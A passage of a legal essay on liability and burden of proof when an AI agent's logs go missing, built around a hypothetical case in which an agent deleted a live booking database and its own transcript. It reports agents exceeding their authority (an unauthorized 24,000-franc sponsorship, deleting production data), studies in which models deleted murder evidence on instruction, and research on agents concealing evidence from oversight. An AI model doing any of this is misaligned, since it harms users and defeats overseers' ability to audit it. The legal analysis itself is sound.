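The rule also favours whoever controls the evidence. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) explains that a court will not order a company to give a claimant access to its system until she shows why she needs it, which she often can't do without that access. The paper examines 24 proceedings in which someone sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. Courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them. In one of the exceptions, *State v. Pickett*, the defendant could point to a flaw that an audit had found in a similar program, and that audit was possible only because a court had ordered disclosure in an earlier case.

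The TrueAllele disputes were about code that still existed, so they don't prove much about records that are gone. But Ruiz faces a similar difficulty because she cannot say what the transcript would have shown. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording what groups of agents do, identifies another problem: "the record is produced by the suspects".

Courts can already help a claimant a little. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), a court presumes carelessness if the accident is the kind that ordinarily happens only when someone in the defendant's position is negligent. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that the doctrine often matters in medical and product cases where direct evidence is hard to get. It would help Ruiz less because three companies could have caused the deletion, and Fernhill's terms require her to prove gross negligence, not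 ordinary carelessness.

If the burden of proof stays on the injured party, Ruiz loses to both Fernhill and the developer, and Fernhill loses to the tool maker. Fernhill's loss is the easiest to justify, because the transcript was on Fernhill's own disk.

### Putting the burden on the deployer

Ruiz would prefer a rule that makes Fernhill prove it was careful. She had a contract with Fernhill, which chose the agent, gave it access and benefited from its work. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies would make a company that uses an autonomous system in place of a human assistant as responsible for the system as it would have been for the assistant. If a victim has proved that the technology caused her harm, but proving fault would be disproportionately difficult or expensive, the group would also make the defendant prove it was not at fault.

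Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, is less willing to blame whoever gave the instruction. In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Because the agent chose how to pursue the goal he had set, Yao compares it to an independent contractor, whose negligent methods are generally not the client's responsibility. Yao would look first at the companies that let the agent make such commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation.

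*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports the legal scholar Noam Kolt's warning that if liability depends on control, an operator could escape liability by failing to control its agent. Kolt would instead divide liability according to each company's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. This fits Fernhill better than the comparison with a contractor, because Fernhill decided what the agent could access even though it didn't choose the agent's commands.

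A rule that always put the burden of proof on the deployer would work badly in Fernhill's claim against the tool maker. If the harness stored transcripts where any agent could delete them, the tool maker would have little reason under this rule to fix it. The rule is fairer than it looks when the developer's copy has expired, because Fernhill could have asked for that copy in March.

### Putting the burden on the developer or tool maker

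Hiller and Sewell, in *Presumptions of AI Malfunction*, propose that courts presume certain AI systems are biased and opaque, and leave the developer or vendor to rebut this. They want the duty to explain a system to fall on those most able to explain it. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, proposes a malfunction doctrine for negligence cases. If a model did something closely analogous to a crime, or clearly fell short of what people may legitimately expect of a safe system, the claimant could go to a jury without further evidence that the company had been careless. A Lawfare article argues that products liability forces companies to find and reveal new risks.

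The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies also proposes a rule for cases where a customer cannot tell which supplier was at fault. If several companies jointly provide a "commercial and technological unit", and the customer shows that at least one part of it caused the damage in a way that makes someone liable, each company would be liable to her for the full amount. Courts would consider whether the companies marketed the parts together, how much the parts depended on one another, and whether the combination was exclusive. A harness and a model sold together would probably qualify, but the case is weaker for a harness that works with any developer's model.

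The joint liability would still not cover the possibility that the engineer's instruction was careless, because he was not part of the product. Fernhill could rely on the joint liability only after convincing the court that he had written a clear restriction.

Opponents worry that this would harm the software industry. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* argues that software has been the main driver of American growth for two decades, partly because it has been hard to sue developers for harm that isn't physical. It predicts that tort liability could bring the industry's dynamism "to a dramatic halt". But a duty to explain a missing log would be a much smaller change than general liability for software.

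The more serious problem is that the suppliers often know too little to disprove a malfunction. The developer cannot know that Fernhill left a live credential on the test system, and a tool maker may receive only usage statistics. If suppliers had to disprove every malfunction, a deployer that had given a reckless instruction would be better off without its transcript.

### Making each company answer for its own records

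Yao's proposal comes closest to a solution. A company that controls an agent's logging would have to preserve tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions. Yao would treat missing, incomplete or self-serving records as evidence of defective design and allow a court to draw an adverse inference or shift the burden of proof to that company. The company has a conflict of interest when it is the one most likely to be liable and also controls the main evidence.

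This would let a court divide the question of what happened, so that neither Fernhill nor the tool maker had to explain events that only the other could have recorded. Fernhill would explain the instruction, the permissions and any approval, and the tool maker would explain what the harness passed to the model.

However, a rule about evidence cannot set how careful a company has to be. In their critique, *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Bertolini and Episcopo examine, among other points, the Expert Group's greater reliance on rules of evidence than on rules of substance. At Fernhill, a court could presume that the engineer set no limits, but someone would still have to decide what a reasonable company does with an agent before the court could tell whether that was grossly negligent.

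It may also be unclear who controlled a record. Fernhill owned the disk, but the tool maker's software set the folder where the record was saved. And the rule has to cover records that a company should have kept, because otherwise the company could avoid it by never making any.

The developer's expired copy is a harder case because the developer followed its published schedule and nobody had asked it to keep the copy longer. Cen and colleagues write that disputes over what a company retained or deleted recur in AI cases, and that a developer that isn't a party to the lawsuit has stronger protection against an order to hand anything over. A rule that punished every scheduled deletion would strongly discourage developers from making privacy promises.

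### Making liability strict

A company that is strictly liable must pay for certain kinds of harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Ruiz's claim would then not depend on the engineer's care or the agent's purpose. Yao cites David Vladeck, who argued in 2014 that advanced AI undermines the usual assumptions about principals and agents so thoroughly that strict liability may be the only stable solution. Phillip Morgan has developed the position by comparing legal systems. Yao prefers rules based on fault, but accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when the evidence is genuinely unavailable.

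Strict liability would be the quickest way to get Ruiz her money. But the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies recommended it for technology that operates in non-private environments and typically causes significant harm, such as robots in public places. An agent that tidies a booking company's test system doesn't fit that category well. Where strict liability does apply, the group would place it on whoever has more control over the risk, which could be the company providing continuous technical support instead of the one using the product.

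Strict liability also leaves Fernhill's dispute with the tool maker almost unchanged. Even strict product liability requires a defect, and Fernhill would need the transcript to find out whether the harness had one. The companies, rather than Ruiz, would have to argue over the missing record. That may be an improvement, since companies can insure themselves and negotiate contracts in advance. But as Yao points out, insurance determines who pays, and somebody still has to work out who was responsible.

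| Rule | Ruiz sues Fernhill | Fernhill sues the tool maker | Ruiz sues the developer after its copy expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The injured party proves everything | Ruiz loses | Fernhill loses | Ruiz loses |
| The deployer bears the burden | Fernhill pays unless it proves it was careful | Fernhill loses | Ruiz loses, but can sue Fernhill |
| The developer or tool maker bears the burden | No help to Ruiz | The tool maker pays unless it clears the harness | The developer pays unless it clears the model |
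| Each company answers for its own records | Fernhill must prove what limits it set | Depends on who left the transcript within the agent's reach | Ruiz loses unless the developer had a reason to keep the copy |
| Liability is strict | Fernhill pays | Fernhill must still prove a defect | Ruiz must still prove a defect |

Of these rules, only holding companies responsible for their own records makes the result depend on who could have saved the evidence, so it gives each company a reason to save it.

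### Why a company might prefer to have no log

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why someone known to hold evidence should expect to lose by staying silent. In a simple example, ten companies each have a log that would lead a court to award a different sum against them, from $0 to $9,000 in steps of $1,000. If all ten stay silent, the court can't tell them apart and awards the average, $4,500, against each. The five companies whose logs would lead to smaller awards therefore produce their logs. The average for the remaining five rises to $7,000, so the companies at $5,000 and $6,000 produce theirs too. This continues until only the company with the worst log has nothing to gain by producing it.

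The argument fails if the court doesn't know who has a log, and a dishonest company can plausibly claim it has none if its agent sometimes wipes its own transcript. If ten more companies with the same range of facts lost their logs by accident, the average award against a silent company would settle at about $5,357. The four companies with the worst logs would stay silent and pay that instead of $6,000 to $9,000. The ten honest companies would pay it too, though they would have paid $4,500 on average if their logs had survived.

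Companies also decide how to store logs before they know what the logs will show. If a customer can prove nothing without the log, a company that keeps no logs pays nothing, while one that keeps good logs pays an average of $4,500 a claim. If a company whose log is missing must instead pay the full $9,000 unless it can prove it wasn't responsible, keeping good logs saves it an average of $4,500 a claim.

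Among the 300 customers, putting the burden on the deployers produced 200 wrong results, against 100 under the ordinary rule, but only because every transcript was missing. If that burden led more than half of the deployers to protect their transcripts, fewer than 150 would be missing and there would be fewer than 100 wrong results, assuming courts judge correctly when they have the transcript. Nobody has measured how companies would respond, but a large response seems likely because protecting a log costs a firm like Fernhill so little.

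The penalty can also be too harsh. A company that had to pay even when a fire at a data centre destroyed a well-protected log would be punished for bad luck. It might then keep extra copies or never delete anything, which would put more passwords and customers' details at risk. Allman blames the same kind of hoarding on the old American sanctions for negligent losses.

Penalties aimed at the agent itself can fail for a different reason. Gans and Holden (2026) show in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that no penalty or frequency of audits can deter every type of agent if the burden of erasing the evidence is smaller than the agent's gain from breaking the rules. The legal rule should therefore give people a reason to put the log where the agent can't erase it.

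### A proposal for a graduated rule

The following rule is a proposal, which no court or legislature has adopted. It starts from Yao's idea that companies should answer for the records they control, and adjusts the consequence to how the record disappeared:

| How the log disappeared | Consequence | How the company can respond |
|---|---|---|
| An outside event destroyed a sound log | No inference | Prove that the log was sound and what destroyed it |
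| The log was within the agent's reach, or the company never kept one | The court presumes facts that the log would have shown | Disprove them with other evidence |
| A person meant the log to disappear | The court may treat those facts as proved, or give judgment against the company | Show that nobody meant it |

A log is sound if it meets the logging standard proposed above for an agent with that much access, which means it is stored in a separate account that the agent can't use its credentials to change. The company has to prove that its log is sound because it knows how it stored the log and the customer doesn't. Signatures alone are not enough because, according to Zhao, a company's own signed entries can't prove that it recorded everything.

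Outside events include fires, failures at the hosting company and attacks by strangers. An agent's mistake doesn't count, however surprising, because the company deployed the agent. Scheduled deletion leads to no inference if the log had reached the end of its required retention period. A developer's temporary copy would have no such period, but a letter identifying the session would oblige the developer to keep any copy it still had.

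The presumption would apply even if the agent deleted the log by accident, because it rests on the fact that the company could have protected the log and the customer could not. The court would not have to decide whether the agent was hiding something, which it usually can't do. The presumption also would not imply that the log contained evidence against the company, since an agent that deletes the disk holding a log will almost certainly destroy the log whatever it contains.

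To use this rule, the customer would first have to prove that she suffered a loss and that the agent's actions contributed to it. She would then state a specific fact that the log would have shown, which would have to be plausible given the surviving evidence. The company could disprove that fact on the balance of probabilities with emails, testimony or another company's records. If the evidence was evenly balanced, the company would lose on that fact.

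The presumption would cover only instructions, permissions, approvals, the contents of the model's context and the agent's actions. It would not cover the agent's state of mind, because even an intact log often leaves that in doubt. If a court could presume that the agent meant to conceal evidence, a careless choice of folder might expose a company to punitive damages.

The severe sanctions would require a person who wanted the log gone, such as a manager who tells an agent to delete it. The agent might not refuse. *I must delete the evidence* describes versions of its tests, tried during their design, in which a fictional chief executive said outright that he had killed an employee. Many models, including Google's Gemini 2.5, still deleted the evidence, though GPT-4.1 refused when he explicitly mentioned murder. Those models are old now, but a court should look for the person's purpose whether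 or not a newer model would have objected. If the agent deleted the log on its own initiative, only the presumption would apply, however deliberate the deletion looked.

Rule 37(e) would be an obstacle in American federal courts, so a legislature would probably have to create the presumption in the law on liability for AI agents rather than as a sanction for losing evidence. The EU could attach it to the logging duties in the AI Act, but only for high-risk systems and only from December 2027. The legal technology site ComplexDiscovery points out that lawsuits will be filed before then.

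### The booking case under the proposed rule

Ruiz would begin with her receipt, her bill for the replacement rooms and the infrastructure provider's record of the two deletions. Because the transcript was on a disk that the agent could delete, she could ask the court to presume that the engineer did not limit the agent to the test system and that nobody checked and approved the deletion.

If the court presumes that the engineer didn't write a restriction, that would largely settle which of the three equally likely explanations to accept. Two of them, that the harness dropped a clear restriction and that the model ignored one, assume that he wrote one. The remaining explanation is that he gave a careless instruction.

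Fernhill could call the engineer to testify that he wrote "test system only". A court might believe him, particularly if he had told a colleague the same thing that evening or written it in a task list. But Fernhill could have asked for the developer's copy at any time until 2 April, and the judge could consider its failure to do so when weighing his testimony. If the judge couldn't decide whether he wrote it, Fernhill would lose on that point.

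Ruiz would still have to persuade the court that Fernhill was grossly negligent. She could argue that it put no limits on an agent running on a machine where a live credential had been left unsecured. That seems a good argument, but the missing transcript would not be a substitute for it.

On the evidence so far, the presumption about the engineer has a two in three chance of being wrong. That puts Fernhill at a real disadvantage, but the disadvantage is easier to accept because Fernhill could have protected the transcript for less than $3 a month, while Ruiz had no way to protect it.

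In the claim against the tool maker, Fernhill would be asking for the presumption. It would have to prove that its engineer wrote the restriction without relying on a presumption, since its own staff should know what the engineer wrote. If it proved this, and the harness had put the transcript within the agent's reach without warning, the court could presume that the harness had dropped the restriction from the model's context.

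But Fernhill let the developer's copy expire, which would have shown what was in the context. A claimant who knows about an incident and doesn't ask for a record it could have obtained should not benefit from that record's absence. Fernhill would therefore have to prove its case against the tool maker without a presumption. It could have relied on one if it had written to the developer for the copy on 4 March and the developer had refused.

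Ruiz would get no presumption against the developer either, because the copy expired on a published schedule before anyone asked for it. If Fernhill had sent a letter requesting the copy and the developer had let it expire anyway, Ruiz could ask the court to presume that the restriction was in the model's context and that the model violated it.

### Objections to the rule

A small deployer may not know that the transcript exists. A presumption could ruin a freelance web designer with one laptop, while a large company could easily absorb the same loss. The rule should therefore apply only to a company that could reasonably have protected the log. If the designer had not changed the harness's settings and had no warning, the presumption would fall on the tool maker instead. Fernhill employs engineers and stores other people's bookings, so it would have to answer to Ruiz and then seek reimbursement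 from the tool maker. Courts would have some trouble deciding the cases in between.

This leaves the designer's customer with the disadvantage of suing a distant software company, but insurance could help. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies thought compulsory cover more suitable where harm is frequent or severe and the operator is unlikely to be able to pay. Yao notes that in March 2026 the insurer HSB announced AI liability cover for small businesses, and suggests lower premiums for systems with good safeguards and logs. An insurer that has to pay when logs are missing would have a strong reason to check where its customers keep their logs.

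Contracts could also undo much of the rule. A tool maker can write in its standard terms that the customer is responsible for all logs, or cap its own liability at a month's subscription. JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* advises deployers to check what a vendor will reimburse and how liability caps interact with AB 316. Companies should be free to agree on which of them ultimately pays, and a deployer that accepts responsibility for logs in exchange for a lower price has made a fair bargain. But their agreement should not affect Ruiz, who never saw it. A tool maker also should not be able to disclaim responsibility for an unsafe default it didn't disclose.

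Fernhill's contract with Ruiz is harder to deal with because it excludes losses unless the company was grossly negligent, and the proposal leaves that exclusion in place. Where the law allows it, Fernhill could respond to the new presumption by excluding more losses. Although the presumption makes facts easier to prove, it can't help a customer who has validly given up her claim.

The last objection is that claimants will exploit gaps in the record. After Fernhill announced that it had lost its recent bookings, anyone could claim to have paid for twenty rooms. The presumption wouldn't help them, because it covers only what the agent was told and what it did, and a customer must still prove her own booking. A customer also couldn't claim that the transcript would have shown the engineer ordering the agent to destroy the live database, because no surviving evidence makes this plausible.

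A claimant might also wait until a log expires and then sue. The 18-month retention period gives most customers enough time to sue before then. Someone who knew about the loss and let the period run out would get no presumption, just as Fernhill gets none against the tool maker. Some dishonest claims would still succeed because a company couldn't find the evidence to answer them. A company worried about either dishonest or honest claims can keep the log where the agent can't delete it.
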